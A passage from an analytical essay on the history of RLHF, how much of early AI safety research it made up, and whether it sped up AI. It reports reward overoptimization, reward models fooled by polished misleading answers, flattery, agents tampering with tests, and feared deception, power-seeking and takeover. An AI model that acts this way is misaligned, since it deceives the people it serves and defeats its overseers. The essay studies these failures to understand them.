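[e^*p* / (e^*p* + e^*m*)] × (*q*₁*q*₂ … *q*ₙ)^(1/*n*),

where *p* is the reply's preference score, *m* is the average preference score, and each *q* is the estimated probability that the reply obeys one of the *n* rules. Suppose there are only two rules. A reply one point above average that very probably obeys both (0.95 each) gets 0.73 × 0.95, or 0.69. A more appealing reply, two points above average, gets only 0.44 if it has a 25% chance of obeying one rule and is certain to obey the other.

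Training Sparrow only on rater preferences made it more popular with raters but also more likely to break rules. When it was trained with both preference and rule rewards, raters who tried to make it break a rule succeeded 8% of the time. When Sparrow gave evidence for a factual answer, raters found the answer plausible and supported 78% of the time. But rating replies one at a time can't reveal a bias that shows only across many replies. On a test about social stereotypes, the average bias score rose from 0.05 to 0.10 after reinforcement learning, on a scale where 0 is balanced and 1 means always favoring the stereotype. Much of the increase seems to have come from the model answering more of the questions instead of declining.

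Glaese and colleagues chose dialogue for Sparrow partly to prepare for using AI to help supervise AI, as in debate. The work also had a commercial use. *What just happened* calls Sparrow important for the later development of Gemini and quotes DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, as saying, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Hassabis had expected the approach to fail because it seemed too easy.

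Dario Amodei and Tom Brown, who had both worked on the 2017 video-clip experiments, took the method to Anthropic. In the company's first paper on an assistant, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) gave safety as a motive, writing that problems in controlling AI might have "truly devastating results" if future systems were more powerful and more widely used. They compared models that learned to rank answers with models that learned only to imitate good ones. Ranking worked much better where quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries, but made little difference where an answer either passes or fails, as with code that is run against tests.

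*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) then applied the full method to models with up to 52 billion parameters. Crowdworkers chatted with a model and picked the more helpful of two replies at each turn. In a separate task, they tried to provoke bad behavior and picked the more harmful reply. This produced about 118,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 44,000 for harmlessness. A reward model trained on only one of these sets did much worse than chance on the other, presumably because the most helpful answer to a request for a bank robbery plan is also the most harmful. Training on both sets largely solved the problem. Crowdworkers preferred the finished assistant to professional writers about 57% of the time, though Bai and colleagues warned against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

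Chatbots could also be built without reinforcement learning. LaMDA, a Google dialogue model of the same period, learned from human ratings through supervised learning and ranking instead. The early experiments were clearly relevant to later systems, but that does not mean they were indispensable.

### Earlier warnings and later failures

Several failures that researchers had described before 2021 reappeared in these systems. Bai and colleagues tested for overoptimization by splitting their comparisons in half and training a separate reward model on each half. They then trained policies against one reward model and scored the results with both. The scores agreed closely for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the scores from the reward model used in training rose increasingly far above the other's. Larger reward models were less prone to this divergence. The test probably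 understates the problem, because both reward models learned from the same crowdworkers and would share any consistent mistakes by those workers.

OpenAI acknowledged a related fault when it launched ChatGPT, which was often too wordy. The company attributed this to trainers' preference for longer answers that looked more thorough and to excessive optimization against the reward model, for which it cited the 2020 summarization paper. It gave no measurements of the wordiness. InstructGPT had also tended to hedge too much. Asked what happens when someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin, it replied that there was no way to predict the outcome accurately. Ouyang and colleagues suspected that they had caused this by telling contractors to reward humility.

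A more serious worry was that training an AI to convince people might teach it to deceive them, as Irving and colleagues had warned about debate in 2018. Anthropic's crowdworkers were easy to convince. Bai and colleagues, who had not expected them to check facts, found that they often preferred replies with broken web links. Researchers and crowdworkers agreed on only about 63% of comparisons, whereas researchers and raters had agreed on 77% when comparing summaries in 2020.

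The reward models acquired the same weakness. On a separate set of comparisons that Anthropic wrote to test for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the best reward model chose the better reply 86% of the time, above an average human score of 75%. But it was confidently wrong about three comparisons, each time preferring a polished, misleading answer to an honest admission of ignorance. One misleading answer, about American presidential elections, gave the wrong number of electors. Anthropic's researchers had written that answer, and the reward model had trained only on text from AI models, so the example shows that the reward model could be fooled but is not evidence that a policy had learned to do so.

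Nakano and colleagues saw the same danger in WebGPT's citations. Training rewarded the model for citing sources that raters would find convincing, even if those sources misrepresented the evidence as a whole. They saw early signs of this in the model's tendency to accept the assumptions in a question. When asked whether people who dream of doing something and make a wish will succeed, it answered that wishes can come true "by the power of thought". Nakano and colleagues suggested debate as a remedy, since an opponent could cite the evidence on the other side.

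In 2018, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei warned that rewarding user satisfaction could lead to manipulation. The clearest case in a widely used product is the flattery that followed the GPT-4o update of 2025. This mild form of manipulation can occur even if the model doesn't plan to manipulate anyone.

### Human judgments and other rewards in 2026

Human preferences are now one source of reward among several. In Anthropic's *Constitutional AI* (2022), human comparisons still trained the model to be helpful, but an AI model guided by written principles replaced humans in judging harm. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) attributes the appeal of AI feedback to the difficulty of collecting enough human labels. The survey calls RLHF effective but describes its single score as opaque and prone to overoptimization.

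For mathematics and programming, developers often need no reward model, because a program can check whether an answer is correct or whether code passes its tests. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, recommends making tasks checkable by program when possible, because such a check takes little compute, always gives the same result and has fewer flaws for a policy to exploit. Learned reward models remain useful for open-ended helpfulness, which no program can check. This division fits a 2021 finding by Askell and colleagues that learning to rank answers helped with matters of degree but not with pass-or-fail tasks. Program checks are also a return to the programmed scores that the 2017 experiments had set out to replace, and they share the old weakness that agents can game them, as some have done by tampering with their tests.

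A rubric, which is a list of explicit criteria, falls between these two kinds of reward. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes a language model judging an answer on each criterion and the program combining the results into one reward. Sparrow's rules worked similarly, with the judge being a reward model trained on human reports of violations. Rubrics extend automatic grading to open-ended work, but they depend heavily on how well the judge applies them.

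*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) uses human preferences as the main signal for training a model that writes a rubric for each question. Another language model grades research reports against that rubric, and the grades are used to train the agent that writes the reports.

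## How large a part of the field this work was

The later success of RLHF makes the early work look bigger than it was. Its core is five papers: a 2017 paper on learning from comparisons of video clips, its 2018 Atari follow-up, DeepMind's 2018 reward modeling agenda, a 2019 paper on fine-tuning GPT-2, and a 2020 paper on summarizing Reddit posts. The first three had six authors each, the fourth had eight, and the fifth had nine. Some people worked on more than one paper, so these 35 author credits belong to only 19 people.

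| Number of the five papers | Authors |
|---|---|
| Four | Dario Amodei |
| Three | Paul Christiano, Shane Legg, Jan Leike |
| Two | Tom Brown, Geoffrey Irving, Miljan Martic, Alec Radford, Nisan Stiennon, Jeffrey Wu, Daniel Ziegler |
| One | Tom Everitt, Borja Ibarz, David Krueger, Ryan Lowe, Vishal Maini, Long Ouyang, Tobias Pohlen, Chelsea Voss |

Of the 19 people who wrote these papers, 11 were at OpenAI at the time and eight were at DeepMind. Eleven of the 19 wrote more than one of the papers and account for 27 of the 35 author credits, so a small and fairly stable group did most of the work.

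A stricter count would leave out Leike and colleagues' agenda, which reported no new experiments, and reduce the total to 16. Some of those 16 may not have been strictly safety-motivated. Radford, for example, mainly worked on building the GPT models. According to a later account from inside OpenAI, only a minority of the company's employees would name existential risk from AI as their top reason for joining, though the share was larger in safety roles. A broader count would add people who ran other safety experiments at the two laboratories, such as Victoria Krakovna, Chris Olah and Joshua Achiam.

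### Counting papers by motive

The most useful count of publications from these years is in Riedel and Deibel's *TAI Safety Bibliographic Database*, released in December 2020. TAI stands for transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to change society profoundly. They tried to list every formal publication on TAI safety since 2016 from 17 organizations that focused at least partly on the subject, including OpenAI, DeepMind and MIRI, and found about 360. They sorted these into technical work, which ranges from decision theory to robustness, and "meta" work on matters such as forecasting and governance.

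Riedel and Deibel did not separate experiments from theory or give human feedback its own category. The shares below therefore combine their totals for technical papers with a separate tally of well-known papers from OpenAI and DeepMind. The narrowest row includes only papers whose main method trains a reward model on judgments of behavior, whether from people or programs. These are the GPT-2 project, ReQueST and the Reddit summaries. The next row adds the EPIC distance between rewards and the two studies of tampering with feedback. The last row adds activation atlases, unforeseen attacks on image classifiers, Safety Gym, future tasks, Circuits and the CoinRun agent.

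| Papers | 2019 | 2020 | Share of the two-year total |
|---|---|---|---|
| All technical safety papers from the 17 organizations | 73 | 50 | 100% |
| Training a reward model on judgments | 2 | 1 | 2% |
| Also measuring learned rewards or studying tampering | 2 | 4 | 5% |
| Also other safety and interpretability experiments | 5 | 7 | 10% |

The 10% figure is a rough minimum for experimental work, because the tally covers only the better-known papers from two organizations. Other groups ran experiments too. In 2017, researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) tried to make Atari agents learn safely by training a second program to oversee them and recognize catastrophes. They concluded that the approach would not scale. A full classification of all 123 technical papers from 2019 and 2020 would probably find an experimental share well above 10%. The human-feedback share would probably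 rise less, since few other groups were training deep networks from human feedback.

The count may also include some papers that don't belong. Riedel and Deibel included a paper only if concern about transformative AI had directly motivated it, and excluded papers that people would probably have written anyway. That rule might exclude the activation atlases, the image-classifier attacks and Circuits, which give other reasons for the work. Without these three, the last row falls to 7%.

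Judging papers by motive keeps ordinary machine learning from filling the database, but it probably favors theory. When a reader questioned the selection, one of the compilers acknowledged that MIRI's papers were easier to classify because they explained their connection to transformative AI. The compiler expected more inconsistencies for OpenAI, DeepMind and UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), all of which also did plenty of research on other subjects. Researchers writing an experimental paper for a machine learning conference had good reason to leave out long-term fears.

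The totals are also uncertain. Technical papers from the 17 organizations fell from 73 to 50 in a year, and Riedel and Deibel could not explain why. The pandemic may have contributed, but they also thought they had missed many recent papers. When they included other organizations, the count fell only from 92 to 82, and when they included blog posts, it rose from 125 to 161. Each item also counts once regardless of the work involved, so the summarization paper, which took thousands of hours of raters' time, counts the same as a short theoretical note.

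They named CHAI, FHI, DeepMind and OpenAI as the largest contributors of technical safety research, an observation that does not depend on sorting individual papers. MIRI is missing from that list, partly because it had stopped publishing most of its work. The inclusion of DeepMind and OpenAI is evidence that they were not a fringe of the field, although their output included theory such as debate and amplification.

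### What the yearly reviews selected

Two other surveys from the period could easily give a reader a more theoretical picture of the field. A donor writing under the name Larks reviewed the field every year to decide where to give money. The 2017 review is organized around research groups that might need donations, and it lists OpenAI and DeepMind under work by other parties. Larks still called the video-clip study "possibly my favourite paper of the year" and counted about 95 papers that addressed the problems listed in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*.

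Ninety-five papers would be a lot compared with the output of any one safety organization. Larks was glad to see them, but was unsure how much credit *Concrete Problems* deserved for one of them, on letting a learner explore without straying far from an expert's policy, because it looked largely like an extension of earlier research on driving. Larks also deliberately gave little credit to work that made current systems safer without addressing the main dangers of advanced AI, because such work might hasten the arrival of unsafe systems. An estimate of the experimental share based on the reviews would partly reflect that judgment.

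Rohin Shah left experiments out of his *AI Alignment 2018-19 Review* for different reasons. He chose from around 500 articles and linked to more than 300. He concentrated on articles with some conceptual insight, and omitted or only briefly linked to those that mainly improved a measured result, since there was little else to say about them. He also barely covered interpretability and adversarial examples, which he had not followed closely.

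Shah's review has a short list of work on learning from human preferences, with one line on preferences expressed about natural language. He wrote that he had left out many recent papers on the subject because it was "a very large area of work". The review gives much more space to goal-directedness, the nature of optimization, and agents that are part of the world they reason about. It is therefore good evidence of what people in the field were discussing, but not of how they divided their working hours.

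### Forum writers and laboratory staff

The human-feedback group looks smallest when measured by online discussion. Between late 2018 and 2020, 94 people posted on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of AI risk, and about 37 of them worked on the subject full time. A researcher who spent the year running experiments might post nothing there, while one who developed arguments in essays could post every month.

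Forum readers' tastes may also have affected which research they counted. A deep learning researcher wrote there that safety had motivated a dozen or so of their papers, and suspected that readers did not rate them as highly relevant because they were unlike the technical research usually shared on the forum. This is one person's complaint, but it suggests how the people best placed to count experimental work could have missed some of it.

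Counting researchers gives a somewhat larger share. Larks's review of 2019 covered about 110 AI researchers who had published that year. The GPT-2 paper had eight authors, and if all of them were among the 110, they made up about 7%. Comparing all 19 core authors with the same 110 would give 17%, but the 19 are drawn from four years of papers and the 110 from only one.

The share could be much larger within the laboratories' safety teams. In 2018, about two thirds of OpenAI's small safety team worked on the language project. The share was smaller among all employees of OpenAI or DeepMind, since most of them did not work on safety.

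Later estimates of staff numbers do not reliably show how many people worked in the field in 2016–2020. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists 10 full-time technical safety researchers at MIRI, 10 at FHI and 30 at Google DeepMind. But its model applies each organization's latest figure to every earlier year, so a group that grew to 30 people is counted as having 30 from the start. Using these numbers for 2018 would probably greatly overstate the size of DeepMind's team.

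Richard Ngo, who joined DeepMind in 2018, writes in *What just happened* that Legg had recently founded two teams there that took the prospect of human-level AI unusually seriously. One studied its safety, and the other, which some employees nicknamed the "danger team", tried to build it by training agents in virtual worlds. Both had trouble recruiting, and the safety team mainly hired people without a traditional machine learning background. In 2019 Leike gave the safety team a talk arguing that human-level AI might be only about six years away. Ngo's impression is that almost nobody at DeepMind except Legg agreed.

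Ngo spent part of that year working with Leike and Martic to train virtual characters to follow written instructions, and says he got little done. He recalls that DeepMind's only language-related work at the time was in game-like worlds of this kind, and that some of it used human feedback. This is one insider's memory, written down years later in an essay critical of the laboratories' safety work. If it is accurate, the safety team was running experiments but was marginal within the company, which would help explain why so few names recur on its papers.

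### MIRI's machine learning agenda

MIRI's published plans also went beyond agent foundations. In 2016 its researchers, led by Jessica Taylor, published a second agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, for a future in which advanced AI arrives fairly soon and develops fairly directly from the machine learning of the time. It was closer to machine learning than MIRI's earlier work, but less concerned with existing systems than *Concrete Problems*. It also assumed that aligning advanced AI would take deep new insights into intelligence, so it was not prosaic alignment in Christiano's sense. Leike and colleagues later listed it among the works their own agenda built on.

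MIRI's machine learning agenda did not last. Taylor had left by the end of 2017, and Larks, who had thought the new direction a mistake, observed that most of MIRI's publications that year were still on agent foundations. People familiar with the organization later said that it did little work on the agenda because its key researchers left. Counting the agenda as half of MIRI's research, as one 2020 estimate did, would therefore overstate MIRI's shift toward machine learning. The episode gives the critics some support, because the field's best-known organization had seen the case for studying learning systems and then let the project lapse.

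MIRI's next work is hard to classify. In 2018 it announced that it would keep most results private by default, and it published almost nothing that year. One of its new projects looked for an alternative to gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks, and it hired programmers for unpublished work. MIRI was also growing. It spent about $1.9 million in 2017 and had an estimated budget of $4.8 million for 2019. Its share of the field's papers therefore understates its share of the field's effort after 2018, and outsiders can't tell how much of MIRI's work was experimental.

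### The academic contribution

All these comparisons leave out researchers who helped with safety without thinking of their work that way. In 2020 Gavin Leech argued on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum that their contribution was large, comparing them with "EA safety", which covered MIRI, FHI, the safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, and independent researchers. Some research on making AI more capable also makes present systems safer, and some research on present systems will help with advanced ones. Academic AI is so large that even a small overlap could produce a lot of useful work.

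Leech estimated that between 84,000 and 103,000 academic computer scientists were working on AI. The relevant share of their work is

*L* × (*C* × *O* + *S*),

where *C* is the share of research that aims at greater capability, *O* is the part of it that also helps with near-term safety, and *S* is the share that aims at near-term safety directly. *L* is the part of near-term safety work that carries over to advanced AI. Leech then assumed that work of this kind is 80% less effective than work aimed at advanced AI from the start.

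With invented values of 95% for *C*, 5% for *O*, 2% for *S* and 10% for *L*, the relevant share is just under 0.7%, equivalent to about 600 of the 90,000 academics. After the 80% discount, they count as about 120 dedicated safety researchers, slightly more than the 110 in Larks's review. One reader who replied to Leech would not have been very surprised by a 98% discount, which would leave about 12. None of these quantities is known even roughly, and Leech warned against trusting the model's average results.

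Leech also listed nine notable academic contributions from about two decades. A safety researcher replied that Leech considered two pieces of EA safety work from 2019 alone more significant than those nine, which fits poorly with the claim that academia contributed as much. Leech answered that the nine were just readily available examples. The same critic guessed that dedicated safety researchers did about 70% of the work when weighted by value, because people trying to solve another problem seldom solve the core of this one. Another reply compared the argument to saying that animal welfare gets plenty of attention because so many academics study animals.

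One reader, who was helping to introduce AI systems into hospital radiology clinics, argued that commercial pressure would produce plenty of work on robustness and on aligning language models. The reader described struggling with changes in conditions between training and use, a problem shared by every company that deploys such systems, and regretted that safety funding had moved toward this work and away from agent foundations. Leech later concluded that the numbers were wrong but the argument was sound.

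The argument makes experimental work a much larger part of safety research, since academic machine learning runs on experiments. But it does little to answer the charge of neglect, because the critics were complaining about people who worried about advanced AI, and most of the added experiments were done by others. Leech noted that cynicism about "academia and empirical AI safety" was common among those people, and thought it had some merit. The wider definition also reduces the human-feedback group's share of the field, from a noticeable minority of dedicated safety researchers to 19 people among tens of thousands.

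Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) used a definition based on subject instead of motive. For *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, its analysts searched a map of scientific papers, grouped by citations, for clusters with many publications on robustness, interpretability or reward learning. This kind of search will include a company's work on making a product more reliable, which Riedel and Deibel would have left out, and miss most research on agent foundations.

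Safety was a rare subject in machine learning at the time. An automated classification of papers accepted at major machine learning conferences found 9 on safety out of 2,701 in 2019, and 26 out of 3,669 in 2020.

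## Whether the work counts as safety research

The 19 people who wrote the core papers are evidence against the charge of neglect only if they were doing safety research. A program that writes better summaries is also a better product, so a critic can accept every experiment and still call the work ordinary engineering by people with unusual concerns. Whether the critic is right depends on why the researchers did the work, what they studied, and whether other people would soon have done the same.

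### The researchers' motives

Judged by motive, the leading authors' work clearly counts as safety research. By 2015 Christiano believed that the simplest plausible way to align an AI system was to have people rate its actions by how much they expected to like the consequences, perhaps with help from other AI systems, and to train it to earn high ratings. He expected simple versions of this to run into trouble and possibly fail completely. People would find consequences hard to judge, and a system might behave well until it could seize control, when it would be too late to correct it. He worked on RLHF to make fixes for these problems possible, so its weaknesses don't show that he misunderstood or ignored the danger.

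Christiano still has this worry. In September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* (2026), he put the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. He was concerned that companies train agents to get as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

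Ngo is more skeptical of stated motives. In *What just happened*, he argues that people who badly want to make a difference can nearly always find a reason why their preferred project helps. He remembers Schulman presenting WebGPT as an alignment project, roughly because a model that can look things up will be more honest. Someone who was then on OpenAI's reinforcement learning team recalls telling colleagues that this was a poor argument. Even a sincere motive would not settle whether the work counts as safety research, since an engineer worried about safety can still do ordinary engineering.

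### The case for building simple methods first

Christiano defended research on RLHF in 2023, in reply to people who thought it had done more harm than good. He argued that most fields make progress by solving real problems one at a time. Few people will care about a fix for a subtle failure of human feedback if nobody has made human feedback work or seen the failure, especially while existing systems misbehave in many simpler ways. A working system lets researchers check which of the predicted failures occur, and it can show that some research is unnecessary. Christiano thought a lot of early alignment work mattered only if learning from people took an impractical amount of their time, and the 2017 experiments showed that it didn't, at least for simple tasks.

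He then pointed out that harder methods, such as debate and recursive reward modeling, need the same components as RLHF. In all three, a system learns a reward from a slow and expensive judge, which in RLHF is an unaided person.

Christiano's last argument was about practical skill. Yudkowsky often rejected plans as too complicated, which Christiano thought showed a lack of experience in getting things to work. Some of the rejected ideas were little more complicated than RLHF with AI assistants helping the raters. He argued that a safety field that avoided everything useful to companies might avoid engineering altogether, and then be unable to carry out its own plans when they were needed.

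Christiano wanted researchers to justify each RLHF project by arguing that it addresses an important failure. He did not claim that every improvement to RLHF is progress on alignment.

The published experiments are good evidence that people can learn about failures from simple systems. OpenAI discovered its raters' preference for copied sentences only by training a model on their choices. The argument from practical skill is sound too, but it also supports the critics' case, because several of the same people soon used their skill to build InstructGPT and ChatGPT. Christiano was also judging his own work. In the discussion of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, he confirmed that he had signed OpenAI's standard exit agreement, which included a promise not to disparage the company, though he disputed a critic's account of what the agreement meant in practice.

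Cotra defended this research in 2022, the same year she argued that plain human feedback would probably lead to an AI takeover. She thought human feedback was still better than training systems only on automatic scores for tasks such as predicting the next word or winning games, and that it was worth shifting laboratories' habits toward using it. It also gave researchers a realistic baseline for judging more ambitious methods.

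Cotra answered readers who said they had learned nothing from the papers by comparing the papers to a company's article about its new system of performance reviews. Such an article won't teach anyone much about management theory, because the benefit of the system is that the company runs better. Similarly, the main product of an experimental alignment project may be tools and know-how inside a laboratory. This is a fair reply, but that kind of value is hard for outsiders to check, and Cotra herself was unsure how large it was. By then she also thought that safety researchers should not spend much more time refining pure human feedback.

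### The hard part of alignment

The most common technical objection is that RLHF does nothing about the hard part of alignment, because it rewards work that merely looks good to people. One reader made this point about Cotra's 2021 proposal to practice on models that already outperform some people. Someone could ask an AI for a cheap fusion generator without thinking to ask whether the design would also make it easy to build a bomb, approve every detail, and still get a disaster. The reader expected any project that measures success entirely by human feedback to fail.

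Christiano and Cotra both accept that plain human feedback may fail in this way. They disagree with the pessimists about when it will fail and what to do in the meantime. Christiano observed that nearly all the arguments for failure apply to systems beyond human level, and that nobody knows how far beyond. He thought it an open question whether systems will learn to deceive people despite simple countermeasures, and that the existing arguments could justify a probability of 50% but not 90%.

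Some critics add that RLHF makes the hard part harder to study, because a model that has learned to avoid behavior that looks bad shows fewer signs of the underlying problem. Christiano replied that researchers can still train models without RLHF. He added that they can also train a model on weak raters' judgments and have better-informed people check the results, which produces realistic examples of a system misleading its overseers. The GPT-2 summaries were an accidental example, since the researchers could see what was wrong with text the raters had approved.

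The objection is correct that the early work did not solve the hard part. Cotra herself wrote in 2021 that the Reddit summarizer had outdone the people who wrote the original summaries but had not really gone beyond what its raters could evaluate. She thought nobody had yet published work that met the stricter standard of a model outperforming its raters' judgment. But research on a method's limits is still research on the problem, just as a study of a treatment that fails is still medical research. The objection therefore bears on how much the work achieved, and is a much weaker reason to deny that it was safety research.

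### Safety research and capabilities research

In August 2026, Ngo argued more broadly that the theoretical ideas behind scalable oversight became detached almost immediately from the engineering that Christiano, Irving, Leike and Amodei did. He writes that very little separates the series of papers on language models from what "a prescient capabilities-maximizer" would have done, meaning someone who wanted only to make AI more powerful and could foresee how the field would develop. His evidence is that Christiano's theory relied heavily on imitation being safe, while the papers all added reinforcement learning because it performed better.

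Ngo also argues that the promised next step, methods that would let people verify what an AI was doing, never came. He knows of only two attempts at more principled research on scalable oversight at OpenAI, and says neither went far. In his view, researchers at Anthropic handed more and more of the judging to AI systems instead of designing ways for people to check those systems.

Sam Marks, who leads Anthropic's scalable oversight team, answered that skipping simple methods is bad science. If OpenAI had gone directly to debate and the trained model had given better answers, researchers would have needed an ordinary RLHF model for comparison to tell whether the debate had helped or the human judgments alone were responsible. Marks also objected to keeping safety researchers away from questions about capabilities, because anyone who studies either subject in depth will run into the other.

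Marks does similar work for a company that sells AI, so he has a stake in the answer. He granted that progress on alignment almost inevitably makes AI easier to sell, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He also said he would have made the same choices in Christiano's position, and would need to change course if those choices had made things worse. He did not think Ngo had shown that the choices had made things worse.

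Ngo replied that asking whether a method works gives researchers very little information. He would prefer them to study debate the way Darwin studied beetles, out of curiosity about what happens. Ngo and Marks disagree about how science advances, but Ngo's reply doesn't refute Marks's point about comparisons, which later experiments on debate have relied on.

Marks's argument explains why RLHF came first, but not why so little followed. Christiano's explanation for that is less flattering than the demands of good science. He had expected debate and splitting tasks into parts to start working with models the size of Curie, one of the smaller versions of GPT-3, and says he was wrong by about two orders of magnitude. He considers this the best argument that the early work had little impact, since people could have waited for larger models and spent the time on something that worked at small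 scale. It is also too strong to say that the later work "never came". Before Christiano left, his team had begun to study tasks in which people need AI help with the parts, which led to the book summaries, and OpenAI published work on AI-written critiques in 2022.

The comparison with a prescient capabilities-maximizer has two weaknesses. First, Christiano had told Yudkowsky in their earlier exchange that he did not rely on perfect imitation, so adding reinforcement learning was consistent with the theory. Second, the comparison depends on the maximizer's foresight. In 2018 few people trying to build more powerful AI thought that human feedback on language was the way to do it, and Hassabis later admitted that he had expected it to fail. If capabilities researchers at the time were mostly doing other things, the safety researchers' motives probably made some difference to what they chose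 to work on.

The papers' content is also more distinctive than Ngo's summary suggests. A product team that wants to improve a summarizer needs good raters, a reward model and a point at which to stop training. It has less reason to deliberately train a policy far past that point and publish the unreadable results. Yudkowsky, who rarely praised work from the laboratories, was pleased that the team behind the 2020 paper had realized the method would break under too much pressure "and then measured how much", which he called unprecedented at the time. When a reader showed Ngo an earlier version of this praise, Ngo called it surprising and useful, and it moved him somewhat toward thinking that the work had been a reasonable bet that looks bad only in hindsight.

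But readers cannot cleanly separate the two kinds of research by their content. *Safetywashing*, a paper that a co-author described in the same discussion, found that scores on about half of the safety benchmarks it tested correlated closely with models' general ability. These included measures of how well a model matches human preferences. A researcher who improves such a score may have made the model safer, or only more capable in general.

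### Similar work by other researchers

Several groups trained language systems on human feedback in the same years to improve translations, conversations and summaries. They did not cite danger from advanced AI as their reason. The table compares their work with OpenAI's first language project.

| Date | Researchers | Task | Source of the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Julia Kreutzer, Joshua Uyheng and Stefan Riezler | Translation | A model trained on people's ratings of 800 translations |
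| Mid-2019 | Natasha Jaques and colleagues | Open-ended conversation | Signs of approval in people's messages, such as laughter |
| September 2019 | Florian Böhm and colleagues | News summaries | A model trained on people's ratings of 2,500 summaries |
| September 2019 | Ziegler and colleagues at OpenAI | Story style and summaries | A model trained on up to 60,000 four-way choices |

Kreutzer had published work on training translation systems with simulated ratings in April 2017, two months before the paper on video clips. In the 2018 study, she and her co-authors asked people both to rate translations on a five-point scale and to choose between pairs. The ratings were about as consistent as the choices, and easier to learn from once the researchers had adjusted for how each person used the scale. Training on the learned reward improved the translations by more than one point on BLEU, a standard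 measure that compares a translation with one written by a person. The study included all the main steps of RLHF, a year before OpenAI published its first results on language.

OpenAI borrowed its KL penalty from Jaques and colleagues, who did not train a reward model on preferences. Böhm and colleagues did the work most similar to OpenAI's project, and their paper came out within weeks of OpenAI's. They started from the observation that summaries with high ROUGE scores often read badly.

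Given these studies, and because the idea of learning from preferences was well established before 2017, it is very likely that someone would have applied RLHF to language models even without safety researchers. However, the parallel projects were much smaller, and each dealt with a single task. None of the three groups was building a general assistant, and a company could have taken years to combine their results with a very large model. The safety researchers probably affected when this happened and how carefully people studied its failures more than whether it happened.

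### ChatGPT and the pace of AI

How much blame the researchers deserve for speeding up AI depends on the same question. In 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate takes place, wrote that OpenAI's experimental safety work had produced almost nothing except more capable AI, although he was less sure about the summarization paper. After the launch, he argued to Christiano that RLHF was the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3 and accounted for most of the product's success.

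Christiano thought that imitating good conversations would have worked nearly as well. He answered that a chat format meant for ordinary users, easy access, and a public that had not noticed how good the models had become made a much larger difference. Habryka replied that good conversations are hard to collect, and that RLHF gives developers finer control, for instance to stop a chatbot from making offensive remarks. He later pointed to Sydney, the version of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that became hostile toward users in early 2023 and had apparently not gone through RLHF. Others thought Microsoft had simply trained it badly. Nobody in the exchange knew how Microsoft had trained it, and InstructGPT's wins over plain GPT-3 don't show the effect of reinforcement learning alone either.

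The two then estimated the damage. Habryka guessed that ChatGPT had the same effect as $10 billion of extra investment in AI, an increase of 2% to 5% on a yearly total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano was willing to accept a figure of this size. He thought OpenAI could have delayed very advanced AI by one to four weeks if it had not released ChatGPT. Habryka put the effect at 8 to 16 weeks, because he expected much of the new money to go directly into building such systems and thought a race between Google and Microsoft might add to it.

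Christiano separately guessed that his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 placed him among the 100 people who did most to speed up AI, but not among the top 10. He thought he may have raised the pace of progress by a few tenths of a percent in those years and brought powerful AI forward by a few days. The two figures are consistent, since 0.3% of four years is a little over four days. But both are guesses, as he said, and so are Habryka's figures. The exchange is more useful for showing that a leading critic and a leading defender were arguing about a speedup of weeks or months rather than decades.

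Christiano also thought that critics were criticizing the wrong work. If safety researchers did harm, he wrote, it was mainly by helping to train large language models, not by adding human feedback to them. The evidence on this point favors the critics. Ngo understands that Christiano opposed scaling up the models while Irving supported it, and he quotes Irving recalling that when the models would not follow instructions, the team's response was "let's just make the language models stronger." Amodei gave safety research as a reason for building larger models, so the feedback work helped to justify scaling even though Christiano had not wanted it to.

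Christiano also defended the work on weaker grounds, arguing that holding back RLHF would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and made progress more abrupt when they found out. Ngo objects that safety researchers have used this kind of argument to defend speeding up almost every ingredient of AI, always assuming that something else would slow progress later. A reader defended a narrower version, in which the final stage of progress is slower if it comes while the world has fewer chips. That may be true, but it is hard to test, and this kind of argument should count for little here because it could be used to justify nearly any acceleration.

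Both sides are tempted to count only the effects that suit their case. Christiano said that companies would certainly have adopted RLHF eventually, which would reduce both his blame for ChatGPT and his credit for the method. Habryka wanted to see RLHF teams at organizations without close ties to Christiano's circle before he would believe that. The translation and summarization groups partly meet this test, although they worked mostly at universities and had no chatbot product. A critic who says that anyone would have done this work can't also hold the safety researchers responsible for most of its commercial effects. If others would have needed two more years, the safety researchers gave everyone two extra years to study how RLHF fails, but they may also have brought RLHF products to market up to two years earlier.
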